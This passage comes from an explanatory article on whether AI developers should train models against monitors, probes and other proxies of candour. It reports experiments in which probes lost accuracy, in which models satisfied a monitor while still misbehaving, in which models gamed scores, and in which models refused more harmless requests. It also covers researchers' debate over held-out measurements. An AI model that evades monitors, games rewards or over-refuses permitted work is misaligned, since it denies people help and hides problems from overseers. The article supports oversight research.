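The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 87–90% when the penalty affected training only through the reward, and to 57%, little better than guessing, when the training signal also passed through the probe's own calculation. A newly fitted probe reached 97–98% in every case. Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two other models to be less harmful, but those models refused more harmless requests. Very long training made their answers much less useful, even though the answers still scored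 well.

In other experiments, models satisfied a monitor and still misbehaved. The favorable results nevertheless count against the claim that training on a measure always ruins it. They do not test the full argument, because none of these experiments rewarded self-report, judge ratings, behavior and internal measures together. Each also relied on something outside the reward, such as a record of opened files, to show that the model had improved.

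### The debate over training on proxies

Researchers debated the same question in 2026 as "training on proxies", where proxies are imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. Critics build on a 2022 warning by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

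Nanda replies that all training optimizes some proxy. Most developers accept this for a model's behavior, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid it for internals. Some goals, such as having a model do something for the right reasons, may even be easier to specify in terms of internals. He also doubts that internal measures are yet good enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect. He argues that researchers should study the technique, not that developers should already use it on their best models. One of the open questions he lists is how much harder a probe is to defeat when the training signal does not pass through it. Fel and colleagues published a first answer later that year.

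Bronson Schoen objected that the real issue is whether any measurement is kept out of training. A developer who trains on behavior can still examine the model's reasoning and internals, which come earlier in the process that produces the behavior, but one who trains on the internals and then sees no more misconduct has nothing earlier to examine. Nanda answered that internals can be examined in more than one way, so if training spoils one linear probe, a different kind of probe, or a probe for another concept, may still work.

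Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, would let developers reward either a model's reasoning or its results, but advises against rewarding both. He thinks rewarding only the reasoning is probably fairly safe, though it produces less capable models. Rewarding only the results leads to a good deal of cheating, but developers can see it in the reasoning. Rewarding all four measures of candour would mix the two kinds of reward. Kaufmann and colleagues' predictions suggest a narrower rule, that mixing does harm mainly when the rewards conflict.

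*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors normally keeping some measures out of training, but says it is plausible that developers could train on all of them if the measures were varied enough. A commenter replied that held-out tests are standard throughout machine learning, because without one nobody can tell whether training produced good behavior or hidden misbehavior. The author compared the situation to raising children, saying that parents seldom avoid teaching a child something just to see how well the rest of the upbringing has worked.

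The commenter has the stronger argument about evidence. Optimizing varied methods together may well make candour the most likely result, but a developer needs a measurement that training did not optimize to know that it was the result. Parents in effect have such a measurement, because they keep seeing how their children behave in situations that no lesson covered.

Developers who want to reward all four methods could get part of that evidence from trial runs. They would train four smaller models, each on three of the methods, with a different one held out each time. People would also rate a sample of each model's answers. If candour rose on the held-out method and in the human ratings in all four trials, they would have some reason to expect the same from a final run on all four methods. The final reward would still differ from those in the trials, and a larger model might find shortcuts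 that the smaller ones missed, so people would have to rate the final model's answers as well.
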